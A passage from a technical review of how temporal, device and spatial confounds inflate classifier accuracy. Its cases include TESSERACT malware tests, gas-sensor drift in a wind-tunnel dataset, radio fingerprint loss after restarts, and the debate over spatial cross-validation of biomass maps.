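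Test-then-train also assumes that the label arrives straight after the prediction. When it arrives late, Prati and de Faria count each example provisionally, using the classifier's probabilities for the possible labels, and correct the count once they know the true label. On real data, this recovered recall (the share of a class's examples that the classifier finds) in some settings but only partly corrected precision. Drift can make those probabilities less accurate too, so the estimate may be least reliable when a warning is needed.

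Sometimes the labels stop altogether. Pfab and Rothering point out that if workers no longer recheck the boards that the classifier clears, nobody learns which of them were defective. They suggest rechecking a random sample.

### Rules from malware detection

An explicit set of rules for tests over time comes from computer security, where attackers keep producing new kinds of malicious software. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three:

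1. Every training example is older than every test example.
2. Within each test period, the examples of all classes come from the same stretch of time. The same should hold for the training data.
3. The test set contains the classes in the proportions that occur in real use. For Android apps, they estimated that about 10% are malicious.

The second rule guards against confounding with time. The third matters for rare faults as well as for rare malware. Pendlebury and colleagues used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (here, the share of alarms that are right) and recall. The bearing monitor described earlier, which misclassifies 5% of sound bearings and 5% of damaged ones, has an F1 score for damage of 0.95 on a test set with equal numbers of each, but the same monitor scores 0.28 where one bearing in a hundred is damaged.

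Pendlebury and colleagues tested two published classifiers on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Ten-fold cross-validation gave F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When they trained on 2014 and tested on 2015 and 2016, following all three rules, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32. When malicious and harmless apps came from different periods, which breaks the second rule, the scores were 0.77 and 0.65. Breaking that rule does not always raise scores. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the same work with 259,230 apps from five years, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) found that it lowered one classifier's score from 0.47 to 0.30 and barely changed another's.

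To sum up a series of monthly scores in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues proposed the area under time, or AUT. For N monthly scores f(1) to f(N), it is

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k+1)] / 2

The AUT is the average score of each pair of neighbouring months, averaged over all the pairs. For monthly scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, the pairs average 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, so the AUT is 0.75. The first and last months count half as much as the others. A perfect classifier has an AUT of 1.

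A classifier that scored 0.75 every month would have the same AUT, and so would one that improved from 0.60 to 0.90, so a builder choosing between them also needs the monthly scores. For example, Kan and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a deep neural network on apps from 2014 and tested both on the next 48 months. Cross-validation gave F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.84, and the AUTs over all 48 months were 0.50 and 0.49. But the linear classifier's AUT was 0.75 over the first three months, 0.31 over months 25 to 27, 0.55 over months 43 to 45, and 0.14 over the last three.

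Following the three rules does not make scores from different datasets comparable. Chow and colleagues compared two collections of apps that met the rules and were restricted to the same years. All five classifiers they tested scored higher on one collection than on the other. The collections differed in where the apps came from, how many antivirus programs had to flag an app before it counted as malicious, and which date the collectors used for each app.

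### Two mines and a retest after 34 months

Platte and colleagues combined held-out devices, held-out people and later data in their study of magnetic localisation. In the silver mine, two people made eleven walks with three phones in a hand-held bracket. Most of the 49 numbered markers stood about 25 metres apart. Of these markers, 46 had a separate label for each walking direction and the other three were places to stand still, making 95 labels. The classifiers were recurrent neural networks, which read a window one measurement at a time. The researchers repeated the training and the first three stages of the test in a former uranium mine, with five phones, two people and 40 labels.

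The test has four stages:

1. Split the windows at random.
2. Test on a phone that supplied no training data.
3. Test on a person who supplied no training data, carrying a phone that supplied none either.
4. Test the unchanged classifiers on recordings that the held-out person made 34 months later, with a phone model that was not yet on sale during the first campaign.

Platte and colleagues report the random split only as a "declared upper bound" and base no decision on it. They compared the stages within each of their 112 configurations in the silver mine. Macro precision was higher with the random split than on a new phone by a median of 0.14, and higher than with a new person by a median of 0.41. The random split scored higher in 80% and 94% of the configurations, respectively. One training setting also differed between the stages, but its effect was about 0.007, too small to explain these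 gaps. In the uranium mine, the best classifiers reached 0.999 with the random split, 0.826 on a new phone and 0.611 with a new person. Each person there always carried the same phones, so the new-phone score may include some effect of changing the person.

Overlapping windows are part of the reason random-split scores are too high. With the other settings equal, median precision on the random split fell by 0.042 when the step between windows rose from 2 measurements to 20, and by 0.256 when it rose from 2 to 100. Longer steps also leave fewer windows to train on, so the reduced overlap does not explain the whole fall. Platte and colleagues ask researchers to publish the overlap next to every random-split score.

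For the retest, the researchers could reach only the rear loop of the silver mine, which has 42 of the 95 labels. The old markers were gone, so they reconstructed the positions from planning documents and from landmarks such as machines and junctions. Two walks gave about 20 minutes of recordings. They scored 299 separate trainings of one configuration on the 42 labels. The median score was 0.41, compared with 0.95 for the same trainings on a held-out phone in the first campaign. The 5% quantile, the value that only one training in twenty falls below, was 0.39, or 16.5 times the chance level of 1/42. These trainings had held out a phone but not the walker. Another configuration, whose 71 trainings had held out the walker, had a 5% quantile of 0.42.

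Much of the apparent loss at the retest has little to do with the mine's magnetic field. For classifiers that read the three components of the field and had not trained on the walker, median precision fell from 0.656 in the first campaign to 0.187 if all 95 labels count. That is a loss of 47 points, which Platte and colleagues divide into three parts:

- 23.5 points come from the 53 labels that nobody could visit. Each of these scores zero, which lowers the precision of 0.422 on the reachable labels to 0.187.
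- 21.4 points disappear when a prediction of the neighbouring stretch of gallery counts as correct, which allows for markers in slightly the wrong place.
- 2.1 points remain.

The last figure makes the classifiers look better than they were, because it compares lenient scoring at the retest with strict scoring in the earlier test. Guessing would also have produced about half of the gain from lenient scoring. It is safer to say that changes in the magnetic signatures lowered the score by at most 23.4 points, from 0.656 to 0.422. That drop also includes the effects of the new phone's measurement error, the reconstructed markers and natural variation in the Earth's field.

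Scoring only the reachable labels also has a weakness, because it ignores predictions that point to the rest of the mine. One type of input had a precision of 0.355, about the same as two other types at 0.34. But it placed 41% of its predictions in parts of the mine where nobody had walked, compared with about 10% and 12% for the other two. Platte and colleagues therefore capped this share at 27.9%, half of what random guessing would give.

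They also checked whether the choice of split affects how well a classifier lasts. Among the 112 configurations, median precision at the retest was 0.333 for those trained with a random split, 0.342 for those that held out a phone and 0.343 for those that held out a person. These differences are no larger than the effect of the training setting, which also varied. The random split had made the classifiers look better in the first campaign without making them noticeably worse at the retest.

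### Why the mine study uses low quantiles

A neural network's starting weights and the order of its training examples are random, so two trainings with identical settings and data can produce classifiers of different quality, and a user gets only one of them. Platte and colleagues trained one configuration 77 times. In 34 of these trainings, the classifier gave every window the same label, with a precision of about 0.0003. The other 43 had precisions from 0.067 to 0.746. The mean was 0.325, about 30 times the chance level of 1/95, and easily passed a standard significance test. Yet a user would have had a 44% chance of receiving a classifier that had learned nothing. The 5% quantile reveals this risk because it was only a thirtieth of the chance level.

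Their rule is that a classifier may go into use only if its 5% quantile exceeds a chosen multiple of the chance level, such as five or ten. At the retest, ten times chance was 0.238, and the classifier passed with 0.39. The rule needs at least 59 trainings for the worst result to be a lower limit for the true quantile with 95% confidence. Each training has a 5% chance of falling below that quantile, so the probability that none of 59 does is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The 59 trainings took 22 hours on a graphics processor, 0.68% of the study's total computing time.

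The 5% quantile may not reflect failures that occur in fewer than one in twenty trainings. For another configuration, 8 of 282 trainings reached only about 0.70 instead of 0.94, but the 5% quantile was 0.932.

### One later period, and data without dates

The quantile accounts only for randomness in training. All 299 results at the retest come from the same two walks, by one person with one phone, so another 299 trainings would not show how the classifier performs on a third walk. Precision also depends on the choice of locations. When Platte and colleagues resampled the 42 labels, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.48, several times the spread between repeated trainings. Each mine also had only two people, too few to show how much walkers differ in general.

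A longer test can overturn the result of a shorter one. Over the first 24 months, Kan and colleagues' neural network had an AUT of 0.64 and the linear classifier 0.61. The earlier paper had also found that the neural network held up better over time. Over 48 months, the neural network no longer had a lead. Gas sensors respond to humidity, so a test from March to May is weak evidence of how they will work in November. Rolling-origin evaluation adds cutoffs, which helps, but they all fall within the same period. If conditions change with the seasons, the data need to cover at least a full year after the first cutoff.

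All of these tests require knowing when each example was recorded. Some datasets are published with the windows already shuffled and the dates removed. Occasionally the recording times can still be recovered, as when Dennler and colleagues found them in the file names of gas recordings.

Dates can also be wrong. Chow and colleagues found that the build date inside an Android app is unreliable, because attackers can change it and newer development tools remove it by default. Old malware reappears years later, so a collection of apps from the same years will contain a different mixture if it is gathered in 2025 rather than 2019. A sensor file's date may be when it was copied or uploaded, and a device's clock may restart when someone changes the battery. A builder should compare the dates with a lab notebook before relying on them.

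Even with correct dates, splitting the data by date does not help if the experimenter recorded each class in its own stretch of days. In the first two-gas example, no cutoff date puts both gases in both the training data and the test data.

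## The view that the recordings are at fault

Researchers who build gas sensors and radio receivers often look for the fault in the instrument and the order of the recordings before they look at the split. A builder who distrusts the random split of the two-gas recordings could train on the first three days of each gas, days 1 to 3 and 11 to 13, and test on the last two, days 4, 5, 14 and 15. The training averages are then 0.2 for gas A and 1.2 for gas B, so the threshold is 0.7. On its test days, gas B reads about 1.4 and 1.5, far above the threshold. Gas A reads about 0.4 and 0.5, which are three and two standard deviations below the threshold, so noise pushes 0.1% and 2.3% of its readings across. Accuracy is 99.4%, although the sensor responds identically to both gases.

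The reason is easier to see if each reading is written as a sum:

reading = g(gas) + b(time) + noise

Here g is the sensor's response to the gas and b is its baseline. The recordings of gas A all come from one period and those of gas B from another, so they give only g(A) + b(early) and g(B) + b(late). A difference of 1.0 between these sums may come from a real response with a stable baseline, from a rising baseline with no response, or from both. Every training and test set contains the same sums, so changing the split cannot distinguish these cases.

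Someone who knew the dates could try to estimate the drift within each period. In the example, the baseline rises by 0.1 a day during both periods. At that rate, the drift over the ten days between matching days would account for the whole difference between the gases. But this calculation assumes that the baseline also rose steadily on the days without recordings, and real baselines often jump.

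### The wind-tunnel recordings

The best-documented case is the dataset of 18,000 measurements that Vergara and colleagues published in 2013. Dennler and colleagues found that the gases in it had been recorded in separate batches. Vergara's group placed 72 metal-oxide sensors, in nine modules of eight, in a wind tunnel 2.5 metres long. They measured ten gases over 16 months, at six distances from the gas inlet, three wind speeds and five heater voltages, with 20 repetitions of each combination. Each trial lasted 260 seconds, with gas flowing from second 20 to second 200. A fan flushed the tunnel for two minutes before and after each trial.

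The original paper described the measurements as proceeding "in a random order", which a reader could easily take to include the choice of gas. According to Dennler and colleagues, the experimenters never alternated gases from one trial to the next, and they worked through the distances, wind speeds and heater voltages one after another. The sensors' baseline jumped between recording sessions and drifted within some of them.

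The classifier that recognised the gas from the first tenth of a second was a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with flat boundaries. Its input was the average reading of seven of the eight sensors on one module downwind of the inlet, because the eighth was too noisy. Dennler and colleagues trained a new classifier for each moment of the trial, each time on a random 80% of the trials, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 94.3% at the start and 100% from second 40, by which time the gas had probably reached the sensors. The gas may have contributed more than the last 5.7 points, since a classifier could perhaps distinguish the gases well without the baseline, but recordings made in this order can't show whether it could.

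The usual remedy is to subtract the first reading of each trial from all the later ones. This removes the slow drift between trials and reduces accuracy at second 0 to chance, because every trial then starts at zero. By second 5 the classifier was clearly above chance again, although no gas would enter the tunnel for another 15 seconds. It reached about 80% at second 35, but this is weaker evidence because the first gas may have arrived by then. Sensors also drift during a trial, and the direction and speed of this short-term drift differed from batch to batch.

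Dennler and colleagues then looked for a part of the dataset with less drift. They kept methanol, ethylene and butanol, which Vergara's group had recorded close together in time. They also chose a module that had drifted less and left out the sensor that drifted most. On the raw readings, accuracy was about 75% before the gas arrived and hardly rose afterwards. When they subtracted the first reading, accuracy stayed just above the chance level of 33.3% until the release and then rose slowly to slightly above 60%, as one would expect from a sensor that detects gas.

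The 60% is a rough figure because it comes from 60 trials, 20 per gas, and so has a standard error of about six percentage points. The module also stood slightly to one side of the gas plume, so a weaker signal may explain part of the difference from 100%. Still, telling three gases apart should be easier than telling ten apart.

The published version of the analysis raised the number of possibly affected publications from 17 to 18. None described subtracting the baseline, and at least one reported an accuracy of 100%. Dennler and colleagues worry that such scores made other datasets, on which classifiers did worse, look poor by comparison. They did not rerun the 18 analyses because the studies used different parts of the data and few had published their code.

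Chang, Byun and colleagues (2023) confirmed the main finding in *A Study of Drift Effect in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor*. Several deep neural networks they trained on the dataset could also separate the gases before the release. Two members of the team had written one of the 18 publications.

Another was a 2020 paper by Imam and Cleland on an odour-learning algorithm that was modelled on the brain's olfactory bulb and ran on a special low-power chip. Their program learned one recording of each of ten gases, then had to recognise the same recordings after noise had replaced 60% of the data. Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023), in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, repeated the test with readings from second 15, before any gas had entered the tunnel. The program identified toluene just as well from these readings. It failed on repeat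 recordings of the same gases. Eight lines of ordinary code that looked up the most similar stored recording matched or outperformed the algorithm on the original task. Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) replied in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had published the criticism.

### Why sensors drift

Heat, chemical poisoning and humidity all change metal-oxide sensors, as described earlier. The wind-tunnel data suggest that the test gases do too, so an experiment can cause some of the drift that later spoils its data. The baseline varied most in the modules near the centre line of the tunnel, where the gas was most concentrated. The most affected of the eight sensors in a module was one that its manufacturer sells for detecting air pollutants such as ammonia and hydrogen sulphide.

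Some of these changes fade within minutes or hours as the gas leaves the sensor's surface, and others are permanent. The order of trials matters because of the temporary changes. If every toluene trial follows another toluene trial, the sensor may still carry a trace of toluene when the next trial begins, and a classifier can identify the gas from this trace before the new gas arrives. Dennler and colleagues suspect that the sensors' slow recovery played a part, because even gases recorded close together in time, such as carbon monoxide and ammonia, were easy to separate.

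Drift does not always continue in one direction. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* tracked the resistance of one sensor array from 2009 to 2017. The resistance drifted for years before stabilizing, and it rose and fell with the seasons and the time of day throughout. The daily cycle alone can make a short set of recordings misleading. If an experimenter records gas A every morning and gas B every afternoon, even a strict chronological split will look sound because each day contains both gases, but the classifier may have learned only to distinguish room temperatures.

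Changes in the sensor and changes in its surroundings call for different corrections, and Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024), in *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, show how to separate them. They used 12 cheap carbon dioxide sensors that had stood beside an accurate reference instrument in Switzerland from 2017 to 2019. These sensors shine infrared light through the air and estimate the concentration from the light that gets through. The probability of a set of measurements splits into two factors:

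P(light, temperature, CO₂) = P(temperature, CO₂) · P(light | temperature, CO₂)

The first factor describes the surroundings, and the second describes the instrument, because it gives the light signal the sensor produces under given conditions. Yang and colleagues use "environmental variation" for a change in the first factor and "instrumental drift" for a change in the second.

To separate sensor drift from changes in the weather, the researchers drew 500 measurements from each month so that temperatures between 0 and 20 °C and concentrations between 400 and 500 parts per million were equally common in every sample. They attributed any remaining change in the error to the sensor. For the sensor they examined most closely, this resampling made little difference in most months, but it did in the two winters. Across the 12 sensors, the largest monthly difference averaged 23.2 parts per million.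 Someone who ignored the weather would have recalibrated sensors whose error had changed only because of the cold. The method counts the effect of anything unmeasured, such as humidity, as sensor drift.

### Radios that change when someone restarts them

*The Chronicles of Radio Frequency Fingerprinting* (Aziz, Huso and colleagues, 2026) traces radio fingerprinting, which identifies transmitters by their manufacturing flaws, to early work on recognising radar sets. In several studies, classifiers that scored well on the day of training did badly on another day. The researchers mostly blamed the path between the radios, since walls, furniture and passers-by reflect radio waves and distort the signal.

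AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023), in *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, tested this explanation by sending the signals through a cable instead of over the air. They used seven radios of the same model, one as the receiver and six as transmitters, so random guessing would identify the transmitter 16.7% of the time. The radios were software-defined, which means that software loaded at the start does much of the signal processing. A receiver turns the incoming wave into a stream of number pairs. If a transmitter of this kind were ideal, every pair would fall on one of two points, one for a 0 and one for a 1. Real hardware scatters the pairs around these points, and the neural network learned to recognise each transmitter by its pattern of scatter.

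In one experiment they recorded each transmitter for five minutes in each of 13 rounds over three days, and switched both radios off and on after every recording. They trained the network on 1 to 12 rounds and tested it on another. Average accuracy was between about 0.3 and 0.6, however many rounds they trained on. In a second experiment each transmitter sent continuously for three days. They cut each of these recordings into ten pieces, trained on some and tested on another. Accuracy was close to 1, even with a single training piece. Since the cable ruled out reflections and the pieces could be days apart, they concluded that restarting the radios was a major cause of the loss.

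The first experiment supports this well, because accuracy was low even though nothing changed in the path between the radios. The second is harder to interpret because each transmitter had its own three-day recording and the six recordings took 18 days, so the label was confounded with time, as in the wind tunnel. The network could have scored close to 1 by recognising the recording rather than the transmitter. The experiment does show that something about a recording stays recognisable for days if nobody restarts the radios, but it does not show that this something belongs to the transmitter. One could test this by recording the same radio after two separate starts and training a classifier to tell the starts apart. If it succeeded, an accuracy close to 1 within a single start would be poor evidence for a fingerprint.

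AlHazbi and colleagues suspect that a restart changes internal settings in the programmable chip or in the converters between digital and analogue signals. They restarted the transmitter and the receiver together, so their results do not show which restart matters more.

They also found a partial fix. They collected 100,000 number pairs at a time, which takes a tenth of a second, and separated the cloud around the 0 point from the cloud around the 1 point. They then counted the pairs in each cell of a 224-by-224 grid, coloured the cells by count, and gave the picture to a network designed for images. Counting averages out much of the random noise. With five rounds of training data, accuracy over the cable rose from about 0.35 to above 0.9.

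They repeated the comparison over a wireless link between two rooms of a house, with people walking about and restarts between recordings. The score was roughly 0.45 on the raw signals. On the images it was 0.6 with little training data and 0.85 with 11 rounds, although results still varied considerably between repetitions. More rounds raised the score on the images but not on the raw signals, so the improvement came partly from the new input and partly from recording many restarts.

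### Later evidence on radio fingerprints

Members of the same group have since looked for the cause. Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2025), in *Shifting Signatures*, found that fingerprints also change when someone reloads the transmitter's firmware. Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2026), in *Beyond Static Signatures*, analysed how fingerprints change when software-defined radios reload the configuration of their programmable chip. Both results fit the original suspicion, but they don't confirm it independently because they come from the same group.

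Other groups report more stable fingerprints, on different hardware. *MobRFFI* (2025), on tracking WiFi devices through city streets, found that fingerprints varied by at most 3% within a day, which is stable enough for tracking. Xie, Peng and Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust RF Fingerprint Identification Using Spectral Regrowth and Carrier Frequency Offset*, identified ten WiFi devices with an average accuracy of 92.76% over five months and under varied conditions. They relied on power amplifier distortion, which spreads a little of the signal into neighbouring frequencies. Their result shows that some features of a transmitter can last for months, though it does not isolate the effect of a restart.

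Temperature accounts for some of the loss after a cold start. Albousayri and Hamdaoui trained a classifier on the first three minutes after they switched on their 12 Bluetooth chips, while the chips warmed from 30 to 52 °C. Once the chips were warmer than that, accuracy fell to about 40%. It stayed above 97% if the classifier also received each chip's temperature, which the chip measured and sent with its messages. Removing the frequency offset from the signal instead kept accuracy at about 90%. When the chips moved to a place with a blocked path, accuracy fell to about 20% with neither change, 92% with the temperature and 60% with the offset removed. Sending the temperature works less well for security, because an impostor could report a false one.

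The same researchers published a larger set of recordings in November 2026, described in *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026). They gave all 31 boards the same hardware address so that a classifier could not read the label from the message. For most recordings, they waited six or ten minutes after switching a board on. A convolutional network trained on raw signals recorded outdoors at one metre scored 99.7% at that distance, 82.8% at 1.5 metres, 96.4% at two metres and 77.9% at three. Accuracy was lower at 1.5 metres than at two, so the reflections or some other condition besides distance must also have changed between recordings.

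The waiting time suggests that they restarted the boards for each location. If so, a restart lowers accuracy much less on these chips than on AlHazbi's radios, and the large loss may be limited to radios that load their signal processing as software. AlHazbi and colleagues expected their result to hold more widely, because two earlier studies had found similar losses between days on other hardware. Neither study reported whether anyone restarted the radios.

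### How to record without the fault

The most effective remedy is to vary the order of the trials, and the details of the order matter. A sensor may drift slowly and also keep a trace of the previous gas for a while. With two gases, the common orders compare as follows:

| Order of trials | Does slow drift give away the gas? | Does a trace of the previous gas give away the next? |
|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | Yes | Yes, it is nearly always the same gas |
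| A, B, A, B and so on | Hardly | Yes, it is always the other gas |
| A fresh random order each day | No | No |

Strictly alternating the gases would have exposed the fault in the two-gas example, where the only problem was a rising baseline. With a real sensor that recovers slowly, however, traces of the previous gas can reveal the current one, because the previous gas is always the other of the two. A random order protects against both problems. Dennler and colleagues also recommend randomising wind speed, heater voltage and every other setting. Where this is impractical, they advise recording each gas in several batches at separate times and assigning each whole batch to either training or testing. The test batches then come from periods in which the classifier has not seen that gas.

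A blank recording is a complete trial run without the gas or, for radios, with the transmitter switched off. The experimenter spreads blanks throughout the campaign and gives each one the label of the trial that follows it. A classifier trained on the real trials should then do no better than chance on the blanks. Dennler and colleagues also call for measuring a reference gas at short intervals, which shows changes in the sensor's response as well as in its baseline.

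If a recording starts before the stimulus, the builder can run a similar check without any new measurements:

1. Cut out the stretch of each trial before the gas or other stimulus arrives.
2. Train the same kind of classifier on these stretches, with the same split as in the main test.
3. Compare its accuracy with the chance level, allowing for the number of trials. With three gases and 60 trials, one standard error around 33.3% is about six points, so a score of 40% means little.
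4. Repeat the check after subtracting the first reading, because this removes only part of the drift.

When a classifier is given only the stretches before the gas arrives, accuracy above chance is clear evidence of a fault in the recordings, but accuracy at chance does not prove that they are sound. Suppose a sensor has a steady baseline but loses sensitivity, and the experimenter records gas A when the response is 1.0 and gas B when it has faded to 0.7. The stretches before the gas look identical, so accuracy stays at chance. Yet a classifier given the responses can separate the two sets of trials, even if both gases would give the same response on the same day.

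When collecting data from radios and other devices that people switch on and off, the experimenter can restart the device many times and hold out all the recordings made after some of the restarts for testing. Waiting for the device to warm up makes the recordings more uniform, but a classifier trained only on warm devices may fail on a cold one. If people will use the device as soon as they switch it on, the training data should include the warm-up.

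All this is easier to check when a dataset includes the time of every recording. Dennler and colleagues praise Vergara's group for including these times and sharing the raw measurements, and note that many groups share only summary features. *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors*, a dataset from Saarland University, gives time stamps for two calibrations of the same sensors a year apart. *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays* (Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch, 2025) provides 700 recordings, including the raw data, made over 12 months with 62 sensors and three substances. The group published them because few drift datasets existed and some of those lacked experimental detail.

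### Recordings that nobody can repeat

Advice on how to record data comes too late for most existing datasets. Repeating the wind-tunnel trials alone would take 54 days of measuring, not counting the flushing between trials, and would require new sensors because the old ones have aged. Experimenters also can't always choose the order of their recordings. A worn bearing does not become healthy again, so recordings of one bearing always run from healthy to damaged. Experimenters can come closest to a random order by starting many bearings on different dates, so that on any given day some are healthy and others damaged.

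Security researchers face the same difficulty. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, trained a classifier on network traffic and electrical measurements to recognise normal operation and five kinds of attack on a power grid. Each class was recorded separately, in a few minutes. The F1 score, averaged over the classes, was 0.96 with shuffled cross-validation and 0.88 with rolling-origin evaluation. Rolling-origin evaluation reduces the help from test windows that nearly copy training windows, but every test window still comes from the same capture as the training windows of its class. Some of the 0.88 may therefore reflect peculiarities of the captures. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge this threat to their conclusions, but they used the data because recordings that combine both kinds of measurement are rare.

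The fault also varies in degree. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) shows that some months in the separate three-year gas drift dataset lack several of the six gases. Other months contain all six. Brain researchers have argued over a similar fault in recordings made while volunteers saw all the pictures of one kind in a row.

Defenders of old recordings can point out that a fault in the recording order spoils only some uses of the data. The wind-tunnel data can still be used to estimate the distance to a gas source, because turbulence makes the concentration fluctuate in a way that depends on distance and hardly at all on which gas is flowing. One group showed this with the 2013 recordings, and another confirmed it on new recordings and later replicated the original result. Dennler and colleagues recommend only the three-gas subset for identifying gases,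 with the first reading subtracted.

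## The view that separated splits understate accuracy

Holding out a region, a later month or a new person usually lowers a classifier's score. Critics of such separated splits argue that the lowest score is not necessarily the most trustworthy, because it measures how well the classifier works far from its training data. If people mostly use the classifier on cases close to that data, the score understates its accuracy in use.

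Suppose a classifier labels each square kilometre of a region as forest or farmland from satellite images. Its accuracy depends only on the distance to the nearest place where somebody checked the ground and supplied a training label. The checked places lie in clusters, so a random split always leaves a test place close to a training place. These are hypothetical figures:

| Distance to nearest training place | Accuracy | Share of the region | Share of the test set, random split | Share of the test set, whole areas held out |
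|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km | 95% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 10 to 50 km | 80% | 25% | 0% | 40% |
| Over 50 km | 60% | 5% | 0% | 60% |

The accuracy over the whole region is 0.70 × 95 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.05 × 60 = 89.5%. The random split overstates this by 5.5 points, at 95%, while holding out whole areas understates it by 21.5 points, at 68%.

People who make maps from satellite data have argued about this problem for years. Most of them do regression, predicting a quantity, such as tonnes of wood per hectare, instead of a label. They usually report the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The same reasoning applies to classifiers, because if a wrong label counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the average squared error is the share of wrong labels.

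### Accuracy as a property of a target population

In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) treat accuracy as a property of a defined population, namely all the grid cells in the area of interest. In *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, Meyer and Pebesma (2022) define accuracy for labels as the probability that the map is right at a randomly chosen location. Once the map exists, its accuracy is a fixed number that checking every cell would reveal.

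Checking a sample of cells takes less work than checking them all. In a probability sample, every cell has some chance of selection, and the researcher knows that chance for the cells that were drawn. The researcher can then use classical sampling theory to get an unbiased estimate, meaning that the average over all the samples the procedure could have drawn equals the true accuracy. Statisticians call this design-based estimation because it relies on the randomness in the sampling design, not on assumptions about the map or the landscape.

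A random sample of cells gives an unbiased estimate of a map's accuracy even when the errors are autocorrelated. Map errors usually come in patches, so a wrong cell tends to have wrong neighbours. But when a researcher draws cells independently at random, landing in a bad patch once does not make the next draw more likely to land there, and on average bad patches enter the sample in proportion to their area. Test cells may lie right beside training cells if chance put them there, because the map covers such cells too. With 500 random cells and a true accuracy of 89.5%, the standard error is √(0.895 × 0.105/500), or 1.4 percentage points, however patchy the errors are.

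The chances of selection need not be equal. Suppose a researcher draws 250 cells from towns, which cover 10% of a region, and 250 from the countryside, which covers the rest. If 80% of the town labels and 90% of the country labels are right, the plain average is 85%, but weighting each group by its share of the area gives 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 90 = 89%.

The same method, probability sampling, works for sensors in service. Pfab and Rothering suggest rechecking a random sample of the circuit boards that a classifier has cleared. This gives an unbiased estimate of the share of defective boards among those cleared that day, without any assumption about drift. The estimate doesn't cover next month's boards, which can't be sampled yet.

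For many maps, collecting a probability sample is impractical. Meyer and Pebesma find it hard to imagine anyone collecting a random global sample of measurements that require a site visit, such as counts of worms in soil. Researchers therefore set aside part of their training data for testing, and they disagree about how to split it.

### The dispute over forest maps

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, used inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries to estimate biomass, the mass of the trees above ground, in squares one kilometre wide. They trained a random forest on 28,225 of these squares to predict biomass from 36 variables describing satellite reflectance, climate, terrain and soil.

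With random ten-fold cross-validation, the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass (R²) was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19% of the average biomass. The researchers then divided the squares into 44 geographical clusters and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare. Predicting the training average everywhere gave an error of 82 tonnes per hectare, so the random forest was hardly better.

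Biomass was autocorrelated over distances of up to about 120 km, so under the random split nearly every test square had similar neighbours in the training set. A random forest given only each square's coordinates did about as well as one given all 36 variables. Ploton and colleagues could also predict a square's position from the 36 variables with an error of about 25 km. The 36-variable model had probably learned to identify places and output their biomass from the training data, and a classifier can identify a person and output that person's diagnosis in the same way.

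Another test used one square at a time, with all training squares within a set radius removed. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer, and close to zero with buffers over 100 km.

Wadoux and colleagues answered that spatial cross-validation, the map-makers' term for holding out areas or buffers, has two conflicting aims. It has to keep test places far from training places while avoiding extrapolation, which means predicting under conditions missing from the training data. Removing a mountain range from the training set also removes high altitudes. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues had already warned of this in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (2017). They still recommended holding out blocks, but noted that few studies had shown the resulting estimates to be closer to the true error.

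To check this directly, Wadoux and colleagues needed a case where the truth was available everywhere. They took an existing biomass map of a rectangle in the Amazon basin, 928 by 1,642 km, and treated it as the truth. The experiment ran as follows:

1. Draw 500 squares as training data, either on a regular grid, at random or in clusters.
2. Train a random forest on 28 variables for these squares, predict the biomass of the whole rectangle, and calculate the true error.
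3. Estimate the error from the 500 squares alone, using random cross-validation, held-out regions, and single test squares with a buffer of 350 km around them.
4. Estimate it again from a new random sample of 500 squares.
5. Repeat everything 500 times for each way of placing the training squares.

The new random sample gave unbiased estimates that varied little. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the training squares lay on a grid or at random, but it overestimated accuracy when they were clustered. Both forms of spatial cross-validation underestimated accuracy, and the buffered form severely overstated the error in every case.

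The distances explain much of this. With 500 random squares in a rectangle of that size, the average distance from a place to the nearest training square is about 28 km. The buffered test allowed no training square within 350 km, more than twelve times as far. For a test square near the centre, the buffer excluded a quarter of the rectangle from training.

This simulation does not justify the R² of 0.53. The African inventories came from logging concessions, with dense clusters of plots and large gaps between them, and random cross-validation was too optimistic for clustered data in Wadoux's simulation too. Ploton and colleagues also guarded against extrapolation in their buffered test by discarding any test square whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data. That partly answers Wadoux's objection, though a square can have an unfamiliar combination of values that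 are each within range.

The R² of 0.14 is not the accuracy of the whole map either, because some places on it are close to an inventory plot. Ploton and colleagues mapped the expected R² at each place according to its distance from the nearest plot, which is more informative to a user than either number.

The two groups were also asking different questions. Ploton and colleagues wanted to know whether satellite and climate variables contain information about biomass, and the result with coordinates alone is strong evidence that they contained little. Wadoux and colleagues wanted to know how accurate a map is, and a map can be fairly accurate near its plots even if the satellite data add nothing. Wadoux and colleagues also complained that advocates of spatial cross-validation had never defined what it means to validate a model rather than a map.

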